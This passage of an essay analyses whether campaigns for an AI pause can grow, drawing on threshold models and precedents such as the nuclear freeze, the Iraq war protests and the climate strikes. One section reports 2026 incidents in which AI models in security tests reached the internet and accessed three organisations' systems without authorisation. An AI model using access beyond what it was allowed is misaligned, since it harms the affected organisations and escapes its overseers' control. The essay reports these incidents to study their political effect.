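Take the crowd with an average threshold of 25% and a standard deviation of 12 points. Its turnout settles at 4%, and it will grow to include nearly everyone only if something pushes turnout above about 8.6%. Suppose an accident lowers every threshold by d percentage points while it is in the news. During that time,

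r(t+1) = F(r(t) + d),

and afterwards thresholds return to normal. The table shows how many rounds the shock has to last for turnout to pass 8.6% and keep growing without it.

| Fall in everyone's threshold | Rounds the shock must last |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 |
| 2 points | 3 |
| 3 points | 2 |
| 5 points | 1 |

A round is the time people need to see who turned out and decide whether to join the next protest. If a two-point shock ends after two rounds, turnout reaches 7.5% and then falls back to 4%. After Fukushima, Germans held vigils in about 450 towns on the first Monday and more on the following Mondays, so they could fit three rounds into three weeks. At four protests a year, PauseAI UK would need about nine months for three rounds, and few news stories last that long.

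A movement gains most from a trigger event if it can already hold frequent protests in many places. It also helps to have a protest already scheduled, as the Stuttgart organisers did by luck. Harrison reports that surveyed experts on protest rated the ability to mobilise and grow quickly after a trigger event as the most important organisational factor. The opponents of GM crops could do this partly because their movement had begun in the 1980s.

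### Harrison's estimates

Harrison had taken part in AI protests and wanted to know whether they could work. Harrison studied the GM campaign in depth but spent only two to four hours on each of the other cases, so the findings are preliminary. Harrison estimated how many percentage points protest had added to the probability of each outcome: 30–50 for Europe's GM moratorium, 10–30 for the German nuclear phase-out, 40–70 for some of the emissions targets Britain adopted in 2019, and 5–25 for the first bans on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer.

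The research was quick and contains mistakes. For instance, Harrison writes that Italy never introduced nuclear power, but Italy ran four plants before Chernobyl. The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Every case is a technology that somebody restrained, and protesters might have played a part in restraining it, so the cases can't show how often protest fails.

Readers also objected to the estimates themselves. The first version calculated the effect of protest by subtracting the probability of the outcome without protest from 100%. Jobst Heitzig pointed out that this treats the outcome as certain once people protest. If a moratorium had a 30% chance without protest and a 60% chance with it, protest would add 30 percentage points, but the original formula would give 70. Harrison accepted the point and changed the definition, though another reader, Jamie Harris, still found the numbers confusing.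 Mikhail Samin argued that none of the industries in these cases could have spent tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, as AI companies might. In reply, Harrison cited the large sums at stake in German nuclear power and questioned whether AI companies were spending more on lobbying than the biotechnology industry had.

The conclusion that has held up best is Harrison's from 2023, that the shortage of powerful politicians who wanted a pause was a key reason for pessimism. Harrison thought protests could raise awareness for now but were unlikely to win a pause. More politicians are sympathetic today. Foot reports that Louise Haigh, deputy to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a trade union conference in September 2026 that the government needed to "heed the warnings" from people developing AI. But Haigh asked for guardrails and international cooperation, not a pause. No party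 in government on either side of the Atlantic has done what the German Social Democrats did in 1986 and adopted the movement's demand as its own policy.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

Between July and September 2026, AI companies disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. OpenAI made the first disclosure on 21 July. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its Claude models had accessed three organisations' systems without permission. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on 4 August.

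These disclosures look like the warning that campaigners had predicted, since AI systems had acted in the outside world without authorisation. But PauseAI UK's sign-ups surged only seven weeks after the first disclosure, in the week of 9 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. "Suddenly the message clicks," Joseph Miller told Foot. The break-ins may have helped by making Coxon easier to believe, but their effect can't be separated from that of his resignation using the sign-up figures.

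Protest turnout fell in San Francisco but grew in London. Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, reported hundreds of people outside the labs' San Francisco offices in July, ten days before the first disclosure. Only about two dozen came to September's rally, which was held on a Thursday morning. The table compares the growth in London with that of the nuclear movements.

| Trigger event | Largest protest in the year before | Time to the next mass protest | Largest protest in the months after |
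|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | up to 20,000 | 39 days | about 200,000 |
| Fukushima, 2011 (in Germany) | about 120,000 | 1 day | about 250,000 |
| Coxon's resignation, 2026 (in London) | about 300 | 73 days | about 1,000 |

London's crowd roughly tripled, growing more than Germany's, but Miller's earlier growth rate would account for most of that increase. PauseAI UK had also been working towards a large autumn protest since well before the break-ins. In June, *One year of PauseAI UK* set a goal of holding a London protest at least twice as large as February's within about six months.

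American opinion on the speed of AI barely moved during 2026, whereas the GM scare raised opposition by 18 to 30 points in three years. This is partly because two thirds of those with a view already thought AI was developing too fast. Worry about GM food reached that level in France only at the end of the scare there. The news may also have confirmed people's existing view without changing what they wanted. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published on 18 September, found that most Americans feared AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

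The incidents were also unlikely to frighten the public. BSE was in people's food and Three Mile Island drove people from their homes, but these break-ins hurt a few organisations that most people couldn't name. They also had a reassuring explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explained that the models were running without their usual safeguards and had reached the internet because of a misconfiguration, which a reader could easily take to mean that somebody had set up a test badly. Anthropic took the matter seriously enough to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate it, but an eight-week investigation gives people little reason to protest.

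People need someone to blame before they get angry. Harrison found that opponents of GM crops talked about injustice more than risk, with slogans such as "Monsatan". Coxon's resignation gave people someone to blame, which the incident reports had not. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported alongside its account of the resignation that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, and a broken promise angers people more easily than a misconfigured test.

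### The November outages

In mid-November a string of technology failures hit large American companies and government agencies, and one grounded flights across the country. Unlike the break-ins, the failures disrupted millions of people's lives. But the Associated Press reported that officials and companies had found no evidence that the failures were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. The link to AI was indirect, in that organisations were rushing to fix security flaws that AI had found, and rushed fixes can cause failures.

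No poll has measured whether the outages changed anyone's mind about AI. PauseAI UK's record march was four days after the last outage, too soon for the outages to have helped much with recruitment. The march by Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion two weeks later drew only hundreds. Stranded passengers could blame the airline, the government or old software before they thought of an AI model.

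### Planning for a warning event

After the next shock, PauseAI UK plans to have volunteers contact every major British newspaper so that articles about the incident mention a global pause agreement. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, they would also protest every day outside Downing Street and wherever the prime minister appeared until the government opened negotiations. The group has launched an online platform, Catalyse, to give volunteers tasks. Daily protests would solve the problem of protest rounds coming too slowly, but the group's roughly 120 reliable people can't keep them up for long.

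The larger version of the plan relies on a serious accident to turn a growing movement into a march of a million people. Michaël Trazzi of Stop the AI Race questioned this in the comments on *One year of PauseAI UK*. He gave a 50% chance that protests would keep doubling, a 10% chance of a warning event and a 10% chance that the government would respond, which multiply to 0.5%. Miller replied that the last two were not independent, because a government would be much more likely to act after an accident. Miller also put the chance of a warning event at 30%. If the chance of a government response were then 60%, the total would be 9%, though neither Trazzi nor Miller had much evidence for their estimates.

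Trazzi also calculated that steady doubling would produce roughly 10,000 marchers by early 2029, so the accident would have to multiply the crowd by a hundred. Three Mile Island increased the size of the largest American anti-nuclear protest about tenfold, and Fukushima roughly doubled Germany's. Leipzig's protests did grow 250-fold in two months, but that was in a dictatorship where people had long hidden what they thought.

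Holly Elmore, a full-time campaigner for a pause, thinks allies who count on accidents to rouse the public are fooling themselves. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Elmore imagines an AI that runs intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have lost interest, and those who hear about it argue about end-of-life care. The next such accident worries people less because they have heard of one before. Elmore proposes explaining the danger to people beforehand, so that they recognise it when it comes.

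The writer Gwern, quoted in the comments on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, adds that people can always interpret a near miss as a sign that disaster was close or, because nothing bad happened, as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The break-ins of 2026 allowed both interpretations. In the November outages, each failure had a separate explanation, much as in Elmore's hospitals.

The GM case complicates this argument. Few Europeans understood GM crops in 1996, and BSE had nothing to do with them, yet the scare helped campaigners because people carried their distrust from one food to another. A movement can also benefit, then, when people blame a shock on the wrong thing. A banking failure or a scandal about chatbots and children might do more for a pause than a lab accident, if campaigners were ready to link it to frontier AI.

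A shock can also speed a technology up. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, frightened Americans demanded a faster space programme, and within a year Congress had voted large sums for science education. If the first serious AI accident revealed that a Chinese model was far ahead, American voters might well demand faster AI development.

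## Why did the nuclear freeze, the Iraq war protests and the climate strikes stall?

The American campaign to freeze nuclear weapons, the protests against the Iraq war and the school climate strikes brought out hundreds or thousands of times as many people as November's march in London, then shrank or failed to change the policies they protested. The freeze campaign is the closest precedent for an AI pause, because it asked two rivals to halt an arms race together and most of the public agreed with it. The other two movements were larger.

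### Five ways to stall

A movement can stall for at least five reasons, and each should leave different traces.

| Kind of stall | What the record should show |
|---|---|
| Willing people run out | Turnout levels off while concern stays the same |
| The trigger passes | Concern falls first, then turnout |
| The government makes a partial concession | Moderates leave after the concession and committed activists stay |
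| Decision-makers pay no price | Turnout stays high, policy doesn't change and leaders keep their jobs |
| An outside event intervenes | Turnout drops suddenly for a reason unrelated to the cause |

A movement's decline is easy to explain in hindsight, because anyone who knows that it faded in 1984 can blame whatever happened in 1983. An explanation deserves more trust if it also predicts something that could have turned out false, such as who left first or whether people came back once the supposed cause had gone.

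### Randall Forsberg's proposal

In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, spoke to American peace groups that wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons unilaterally. According to the historian Lawrence Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told them that the great majority of Americans would agree with them if they asked the Soviet Union to stop too. Forsberg's *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, published in April 1980, asked both countries to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. In the *Scientific American* article *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, Forsberg argued that the freeze had to be complete, partly because that would make it easier to verify.

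The nuclear freeze proposal got little attention at first, according to TIME's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*. That changed in November 1980, when activists in western Massachusetts put it on the ballot, to the dismay of the movement's leaders, who thought it was too early. The freeze won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted. Cortright (2022) notes in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* that the districts voted for Ronald Reagan as president on the same day.

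New England's town meetings took up the idea next. In March 1982, 159 of Vermont's 180 meetings backed a freeze. Cornwall's meeting discussed it between items on a new firehouse furnace and land for a car park, according to *Calling to Halt*, a chapter by the historian Bradford Martin published by Macmillan.

The nuclear freeze movement's largest march was in New York on 12 June 1982, during a United Nations session on disarmament. Michigan Daily's *Disarmament Rally* (1982) gave estimates of 500,000 to 1 million people. Even the higher figure was 0.4% of the US population, far short of the 3.5% threshold.

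That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and dozens of cities and counties, which together had about a third of American voters. About 18 million people voted on it, 10.7 million of them in favour, according to Nukewatch. It passed in every state except Arizona. The freeze got 66.0% in New Jersey, according to Ballotpedia's *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)*, but only 52.3% in California, after Reagan's officials toured the state to oppose it. Five national polls in 1983 averaged 72% in favour and 20% against, almost the same as in 1982.

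### What Congress passed

The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in the summer of 1982, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue*. On 4 May 1983 it passed one by 278 votes to 149. By then opponents had won an amendment that would cancel the freeze if the United States and the Soviet Union didn't agree on arms reductions "within a reasonable, specified period of time". Mackay's *The nuclear freeze resolution* reports that the debate took 42 hours, much of it about whether the resolution would bind the president, which it didn't. Reagan said the next day that the amendments had greatly improved the resolution but that he still couldn't support it (Reagan Library, 1983). The Senate defeated a similar measure.

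Many of the resolution's supporters were not prepared to give up a weapon. On 20 July, an attempt to remove funding for the MX, a new long-range missile, failed by 207 votes to 220 (Voteview, *98th Congress > House > Vote 248*). Since 278 members had voted for the freeze, at least 71 of them did not vote to stop the MX.

The nuclear freeze movement reached Congress sooner than it had planned. Forsberg's strategy for 1980 to 1984 was to win over peace groups, then large organisations, then middle America, and only then enter electoral politics. But Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield announced a freeze resolution in March 1982, and Cortright, who led a disarmament group at the time, says the campaign had little choice but to go along.

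All the major Democratic candidates for president endorsed the freeze in 1984. The party's nominee, Walter Mondale, then lost 49 of the 50 states to Reagan. When the United Nations held its next disarmament session, in June 1988, about 60,000 people rallied in Central Park, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). That was 88% to 94% fewer than had rallied there for the previous session in 1982.

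### Explanations for the decline

The nuclear freeze still had plenty of sympathisers left to recruit when it stalled. The Dutch march against cruise missiles drew about one in 18 of the people who agreed with it. At that rate, the freeze's supporters would have produced a crowd of more than six million, though a single march could never have come close to that in a country so much larger than the Netherlands.

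The timing of the protests is evidence against the common explanation that Reagan's arms talks stalled the freeze movement by reassuring people. Reagan announced new negotiations on long-range weapons the month before the New York march of June 1982, according to the International Disarmament Institute, and people still marched. The Soviet negotiators then walked out of the talks in late 1983, when American missiles began arriving in Europe. If the talks had been keeping protesters at home, their collapse should have brought people back. That same month, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack. These conditions seemed to favor a revival, but no later march came near the size of the one in 1982.

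Reagan's missile-defence plan is no better an explanation for any loss of support. In March 1983 he proposed a system, soon nicknamed "Star Wars", to shoot down incoming missiles and make nuclear weapons obsolete. Martin thinks this made the movement lose momentum. But the House passed the freeze resolution six weeks later, and the polls taken that year were as favourable as those from before the speech. The plan may still have made activists less hopeful, which a poll of the general public wouldn't show.

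The weakened resolution came too late to explain why turnout peaked in June 1982. It may have discouraged activists afterwards, and it explains how Congress could endorse a freeze while paying for new missiles.

Few voters put arms control first in 1984, which explains the election better than it explains the freeze movement's decline. ANES's *Overview of the 1984 National Election Studies* reports that when Americans were asked that autumn to name the country's most important problems, 36% mentioned government spending and 29% unemployment, while 16% mentioned disarmament and 12% nuclear war. A movement that relied on voters to put arms control first was bound to struggle. But the Los Angeles Times' *Public Expects Healthier Economy* (1985) describes a series of polls in which the share naming nuclear war as the country's chief concern rose from 17% in 1982 to 26% in January 1985. John Phelan,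 chairman of the New York Stock Exchange, attributed the rise to the recovering economy, which he thought left people freer to worry about nuclear war. So the movement shrank while more people were putting its issue first, which also counts against the idea that it declined simply because its trigger had passed. AI has never ranked nearly that high in open-ended polls.

The 72% support for the freeze was also conditional. Martin cites a *New York Times*/CBS poll in which the result roughly reversed if a freeze would leave the Soviet Union ahead. Reagan said it would, and also that foreign agents had helped start the campaign. The FBI found no evidence that the Soviets controlled it, but TIME reported that 39% of Americans agreed that Communists had "duped" the movement's leaders. Support for an AI ban also depends on the alternative offered, and probably on who would be ahead when everyone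 stopped. Pollsters could test the effect of who is ahead by asking Americans about a pause that locked in their country's lead over China, and then about one that let China catch up.

### Absorption into party politics

The sociologist David Meyer, who has studied the freeze since the 1980s, considers the response of political institutions to protest the most important factor. He argues in *How to Save the World* that people stop protesting when institutions appear able to manage a problem, whether or not they solve it. Marching takes a lot of effort and seems less urgent once senators have taken up the cause and the president has stopped talking about winning a nuclear war.

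Some of the record fits this explanation. Reagan's careless talk about nuclear war had frightened many people into the movement, so he could reassure some of them by talking differently. According to the Texas Observer (1986), Mondale pressed him hard on arms control in the 1984 campaign until Reagan announced a meeting with the Soviets. Activists had also moved into electoral work. Common Dreams' *The Nuclear Freeze Campaign Prevented an Apocalypse, So Can the Climate Movement* (2015) reports that in 1984 Freeze Voter, the movement's election fund, had 20,000 volunteers in 32 states. They were still interested in the cause, but they were canvassing for candidates, most obviously Mondale, who lost badly.

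Cortright thinks historians exaggerate the freeze movement's decline after 1984. Membership of SANE, an older disarmament group, kept rising, and activists helped cut the planned number of MX missiles from 200 to 50. When a movement stalls after a partial concession, the wider public should drift away while committed activists stay. This roughly matches what happened and is the best description of the freeze's stall, although most of the concession before 1985 was rhetorical.

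The weakness of Meyer's account is that almost any official response could count as reassurance. A speech, a meeting or a non-binding vote would qualify, and one nearly always occurs shortly before a movement declines. Meyer and Minkoff (2004) called for researchers to define such political openings more carefully. The explanation would be easier to test if someone had asked the same activists every few months what they were doing and, if they had stopped, why.

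Martin also blames the lack of a militant wing that could have put pressure on politicians. This explanation looks like hindsight. British women camped outside the Greenham Common air base for 19 years and repeatedly blockaded it, but the cruise missiles still arrived on schedule in 1983.

### Did the freeze lose?

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union froze its nuclear arsenal in the early 1980s. Their combined stock of warheads kept growing until about 1986, then fell sharply. In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty abolishing a class of missiles, and deep cuts in long-range weapons followed.

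Wittner argues that the movement deserves much of the credit. Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms agreement his predecessors negotiated. In April 1982, shortly after the freeze reached Congress, he began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In autumn 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev often met Western peace campaigners and said their ideas had influenced his.

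Officials rarely admit that protesters changed their minds, so their testimony is especially valuable. Robert McFarlane, who became Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that the White House had feared the freeze could weaken congressional support for new weapons and affect the 1984 election. He led a group of officials from across the government that campaigned against it.

Reviewing Stephanie Freeman's *Dreams for a Decade*, Griffith (2025) thinks such accounts go too far. Reagan's negotiators never accepted a freeze. They wanted to eliminate medium-range missiles on both sides, and the United States first deployed hundreds of its own in Europe to have something to trade. On this view, the treaty resulted from the deployments the movement had opposed.

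Reagan's language changed soon after the movement put pressure on him, and the change is easy to date. The treaties are much harder to attribute to the movement, because they came only after Gorbachev took power in 1985, and its effect can't be separated from his. The movement probably made Reagan more willing to negotiate, and so readier to deal with Gorbachev. Even if it did, the first treaty came five and a half years after the march, too late to count as a success under NAVCO's rules.

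### Iraq, February 2003

The Iraq war protests peaked on 15 February 2003, 33 days before the invasion began. Activists had chosen the date at a meeting in Florence the previous November. The BBC estimated that between six and ten million people marched in about 60 countries that weekend. Police counted 750,000 in London, or 1.3% of Britain's population. The organisers claimed up to two million, which would be 3.4%.

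The Iraq war protesters had both numbers and public support. In February 2003, ICM's polls for the *Guardian* found 29% of British people in favour of the war and 52% against. But in the United States, Congress had already authorised the war the previous October, and President George W. Bush compared listening to the marchers to making policy with a focus group. In Britain, the prime minister, Tony Blair, had to win a vote in Parliament on 18 March, and 139 of his own MPs rebelled. He won by 412 votes to 149 because the Conservatives supported him, which also meant that voters could not punish his party for the war by voting for the other main party.

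The Iraq war protests stalled because they did too little political damage to the leaders who went to war, and the elections that followed offer a rough test of that. Bush won again in November 2004, although Gallup's *Public Opinion on the "4s" Through Recent History* (2014) notes that a majority of Americans had turned against the war by then. John Howard, who had sent Australian troops, won a month before Bush. Blair won in 2005, but his majority fell from 167 seats to 66. In Spain the governing party lost in March 2004 and the new government withdrew Spanish troops, but the vote came three days after bombs on Madrid's trains killed more than 190 people, so nobody can say how much the earlier protests mattered. The marchers could not have made any of the four leaders face voters before the invasion.

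Protest had a better chance where politicians hadn't made up their minds. On 1 March 2003 tens of thousands of people demonstrated in Ankara while the Turkish parliament voted on whether to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkey. The motion won 264 votes to 250, but abstentions left it three short of the majority it needed. The Americans had to do without a northern front. Most Turks already opposed the war, and their MPs knew it, so the demonstration may have added little.

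The outbreak of the Iraq war also weakened the protest movement, which had demanded that governments not start it. A week into the fighting, an ICM poll found that 54% of British people supported the war, and police estimated that about 200,000 people joined the London march on 22 March. A campaign to pause frontier AI has no single deadline of this kind, because companies keep training new models and people can object to the next one. But each new model that arrives without a disaster may make a pause seem less urgent.

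Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas surveyed more than 5,000 people at American anti-war protests between 2007 and 2009, and found that Democrats stopped coming as their party gained power, even though the wars continued. The largest rallies shrank from hundreds of thousands of people to hundreds. This suggests that many of the Democrats had come because they disliked a Republican president. The surveys are much better evidence for absorption into party politics than anything from the 1980s, because they could have shown that supporters of every party kept coming. A pause movement that recruits mainly among people who dislike Trump could shrink in the same way.

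In August 2013, Parliament refused by 285 votes to 272 to approve air strikes on Syria. MPs repeatedly mentioned Iraq, but they were thinking at least as much of the faulty intelligence and the long war as of the 2003 marches, which some people credit for the result.

### The school climate strikes

On 20 August 2018 Greta Thunberg, aged 15, skipped school to protest alone outside the Swedish parliament. Organisers counted about 1.6 million people at a global strike on 15 March 2019 and 7.6 million during the week of 20 to 27 September. Participation doubled about every ten days on average up to the March strike, then about every 12 weeks between March and September. Growth had therefore slowed sharply well before the peak, as it would if organisers were running out of willing people, even though they had invited adults to join the September strikes.

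Germany had some of the largest climate strikes, and one group, Fridays for Future, published national totals for years. Organisers usually overcount, but if they overcount in the same way each time, their totals can still show a trend.

| Strike in Germany | Organisers' count |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2019 | 300,000 |
| 24 May 2019 | 320,000 |
| 20 September 2019 | 1.4 million |
| 29 November 2019 | 630,000 |
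| 25 September 2020 | 200,000 |
| 24 September 2021 | 620,000 |
| 23 September 2022 | 280,000 |
| 15 September 2023 | 250,000 |
| 20 September 2024 | 75,000 |

Turnout at the climate strikes in Germany fell by more than half between September and November 2019, before the pandemic that is usually blamed for the movement's stall. Part of that fall may only mean that September was exceptional and November was cold. The pandemic clearly did great damage too. In March 2020 the strikers moved their protests online, and schools closed, so students had no classes to walk out of.

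The climate strikes recovered only briefly when the pandemic eased, which suggests that their decline was not just a temporary interruption. In September 2021, two days before a national election, turnout returned to its November 2019 level. It then fell again, and in 2024 it was a twentieth of the peak.

Partial concessions may also have contributed. On the day of the largest strike, Angela Merkel's government announced a package of climate measures, including a carbon price that it soon raised under pressure from the Greens. The Greens entered government in December 2021. Australia offers a rough check. Its government conceded very little, yet turnout fell from about 300,000 in September 2019 to about 50,000 in May 2021, again by the organisers' counts. Concessions can't explain that fall. Australia also had few infections in May 2021 and its pupils could mostly gather outdoors, so the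 interruption itself probably did lasting harm.

Threshold models can explain how an interruption might stall a movement without changing anyone's opinion. In Granovetter's model, a crowd whose thresholds for joining have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points can settle at either 4% turnout or close to 100%. Suppose nearly everyone is taking part and a lockdown sends them all home. When it ends, only the few who need no company come out at first. Turnout then climbs to 4% and stays there, because everyone else is waiting for more people to join.

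The German figures fit this only partly. If a turnout of 320,000 was enough for growth in May 2019, 620,000 should have been enough to restart it in 2021. Either thresholds must have risen, or the earlier growth must have depended on something besides the size of the crowd, plausibly school friendships. A 16-year-old who marched with classmates in September 2019 had probably left school two years later, and younger pupils had never seen their friends strike. If that explanation is right, universities and workplaces, where people stay longer, should have lost fewer strikers than schools. The explanation was proposed after the event, and nobody seems to have tested it, though a survey that followed the 2019 strikers could have done so.

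The climate strikes stalled mainly because the pandemic interrupted a movement whose growth had already slowed. A pause movement built on students would be just as vulnerable to interruption, and it would lose a large share of its organisers every summer even without a pandemic.

### The movements that never grew

These three movements are famous because they were huge. Historians and even newspapers seldom cover movements that stay small. Somebody is nearly always protesting against nuclear weapons, but most of the time hardly anyone notices. In August 2023, when a film about the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was in cinemas, campaigners marched to a nuclear weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Meyer could see no more than a couple of dozen people in their photographs.

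Large datasets of campaigns have the same gap. NAVCO's minimum of 1,000 participants would have excluded PauseAI UK throughout its first three years and might still exclude it.

The gap makes it easy to draw the wrong lesson from successful movements. Cortright credits the freeze with a clear message, inventive local campaigning and an appeal to moral values. Suppose 1,000 campaigns begin, ten become mass movements, and nine of those ten have a clear message. If 900 of the 1,000 had a clear message, then 1% of campaigns grew large with or without one, and the message made no difference. If only 300 had one, then 3% of campaigns with a clear message grew large, compared with 0.14% of those without, so a clear message would be associated with a twenty-fold better chance of growing large. Someone who studied only the ten mass movements couldn't tell which of these cases was true.

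The nuclear freeze can be compared with one recorded failure. Before 1980, the same peace groups were asking the United States to halt its weapons programme alone, and they drew far fewer than a million marchers. The movement grew quickly after Forsberg changed the demand to include the Soviet Union. But Reagan came to power, talking about nuclear war, within a year of that change, so this single comparison can't show how much of the growth came from asking both sides to stop and how much came from the new president.

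Researchers could avoid this problem with AI protest if they started now. Most of the groups are less than two years old, so researchers could still list them all, record each group's demand, size and recruiting methods, and keep tracking those that fold.

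## Can people with different complaints about AI act as one movement?

Almost everyone who marched for a nuclear freeze in 1982 was afraid of nuclear war. People who oppose AI have at least six separate complaints, and measures less drastic than a pause would settle most of them. Campaigners tried to combine the complaints in 2026, most visibly at the London march in February and the American walkout in October. Residents fighting data centres win more often than other opponents of AI, but they campaign mainly town by town.

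### Six complaints and what would settle them

PauseAI's volunteers mainly fear that people will lose control of AI. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who thinks AI could wipe out humanity within two years. Rehman has put a degree on hold to campaign, and helped organise an emergency protest after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

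Most other opponents object to something AI is already doing. According to The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), 15,000 New York nurses went on strike early in the year, partly over AI, and won safeguards in their contracts. Members of the British actors' union Equity voted 99% in favour of refusing digital scans on set. Sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, led the British government to promise tighter online safety rules for chatbots.

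Military use seems to worry the public most. Research by Social Change Lab, which studies protest, found that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat, Transformer reports. But when Transformer's reporter asked London marchers about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, that week's biggest AI story, they hadn't been following it.

| Complaint | What might settle it without a pause | What a pause on training would leave in place |
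|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Proof that people can control more capable systems | Little, if every country complied |
| Jobs | Safeguards in contracts | Models that can already replace some workers |
| Artists' rights | Consent and payment | Models already trained on artists' work |
| Children's safety | Rules for chatbots | Chatbots already on sale |
| Military use | A ban on autonomous weapons | Weapons that use today's models |
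| Data centres | A different site, or lower electricity bills | Demand for computing to run existing models |

A pause would fully answer only the first complaint. An illustrator or a nurse might still march for a pause, but would have good reason to stop after winning a copyright law or a better contract.

Some people have more than one of these complaints, which makes a coalition easier. The volunteer who wrote Extinction Rebellion UK's account of the February march was there for a climate group, but also as a mother and a creative worker.

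*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 cases in which people made demands of those who build, use or regulate AI. Five factors shaped the results, including coalitions, publicity, and whether people could point to a tangible harm and say who caused it. That last factor puts campaigners against human extinction at a disadvantage. The victories were often partial or reversible. The researchers chose well-documented cases, so the study can't show how often such campaigns succeed.

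### The quarrel over the London march

The February march had a narrow official demand. PauseAI UK's *PauseAI x Pull the Plug* called on the head of every AI company to support a pause in principle, provided that every other company and country paused too and independent auditors verified the pause.

The speeches covered much more. Transformer reports that one speaker, Rachael Kent, who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, hardly mentioned AI. Many marchers talked about data centres and water.

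People on both sides complained. One marcher, who believed superintelligence would kill everyone, thought generic attacks on big technology companies had drowned out the warnings about extinction. This marcher might return for PauseAI, but probably not for a joint event with a group they disliked. A blogger, sayyesdono, made the opposite complaint in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*. The blogger thought there was too much doom and too much praise of AI as a transformative technology, and called this "the worst possible popular front".

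Joseph Miller, an organiser, considers the march a great success for coalition-building and estimates that the two groups turned out in equal numbers. Another attendee, going by online sign-ups, guessed that Pull the Plug supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one. If that ratio is right, PauseAI brought only about 75 of the 300 marchers, and its own following grew much faster between February and November than the joint turnout suggests.

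A PauseAI volunteer replied to the critics that the crowd had grown with little harm to the message. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller argues that having the demand in the group's name protects the group from pressure to weaken that demand. Frieda Lurken of Pull the Plug told Transformer that nobody needs to choose between present harms and future ones.

PauseAI's Matilda da Rui goes further and treats some of the complaints as one. In Shaastra's *Pause before you leap* (2026), da Rui worries that people who lose their jobs to AI may then lose their political influence, because the economy no longer needs them. On this view, unemployment is an early stage of losing control. The argument gives a call-centre worker a reason to care about future systems, but gives much less reason to someone who objects to data-centre noise.

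Judged by turnout alone, the coalition was probably worthwhile. Suppose each group could bring 150 people. If a third of PauseAI's supporters refused to march with Pull the Plug, the joint march would still draw 250, and it would also attract people who would skip a march of fewer than 200. But in Wouters and Walgrave's experiment, Belgian politicians responded to how much marchers agreed as well as to how many there were. A narrow demand also attracts some people. Robin Sloan joined the July march in San Francisco because its demand was clear and achievable, and would have skipped a march against AI in general.

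The October walkout was broader still, with Irreplaceable listing 18 partners, including the Sunrise Movement, Food & Water Watch, Public Citizen and Stop the AI Race. National Nurses United was the only trade union among them, although union leaders had helped found Irreplaceable. The appeal included a promise not to give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives" for AI profit. Outside OpenAI's office, KQED saw signs about water and about unelected technology companies. Only about two dozen people were there, despite the long list of partners.

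The list also leaned left, with groups such as the Women's March and Schools Drop ICE, a campaign whose name would put off many Republicans. That matters because AI is not yet a strongly partisan issue. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight policy areas better than Donald Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

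A coalition can keep its demand narrow only if its organisers agree on the speakers as well as the slogan, and the organisers in London seem to have agreed mainly on the slogan.

### Peculiar, Missouri

In 2024 the developer Diode Ventures wanted to build a $1.5 billion data centre in Peculiar, a town of fewer than 6,000 people. Baxtel's *Diode Ventures* lists a 508-acre site with seven buildings of about 300,000 square feet each. The town had already changed its zoning code to allow data centres, according to Data Center Dynamics.

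That August the town's board of aldermen stopped considering data centres for 100 days. Bassett (2024), in *Peculiar places 100-day moratorium on data centers*, counted 60 people in a packed chamber. That is about 1% of the town's population, though some may have come from elsewhere.

Opponents learned from other towns. Chad Buck, a property developer who lived nearby, visited data centres in Nebraska with neighbours and posted pictures on the Facebook page Don't Dump Data on Peculiar. Press Herald reports that Buck also sought contributions from people who had fought data centres elsewhere, including a campaigner in Indiana.

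In October the planning commission split three to three, and the aldermen then voted unanimously to remove data centres from the zoning code. Bassett's *Peculiar unanimously kills data center* describes 13 residents speaking against the project, and nothing in it concerns superhuman AI. One resident, a widow who lived across the road, said nobody would consider buying her house. An alderman accused the town's staff of comparing data centres to computer manufacturing and leaving out how much water and power they needed.

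### Counting the blocked projects

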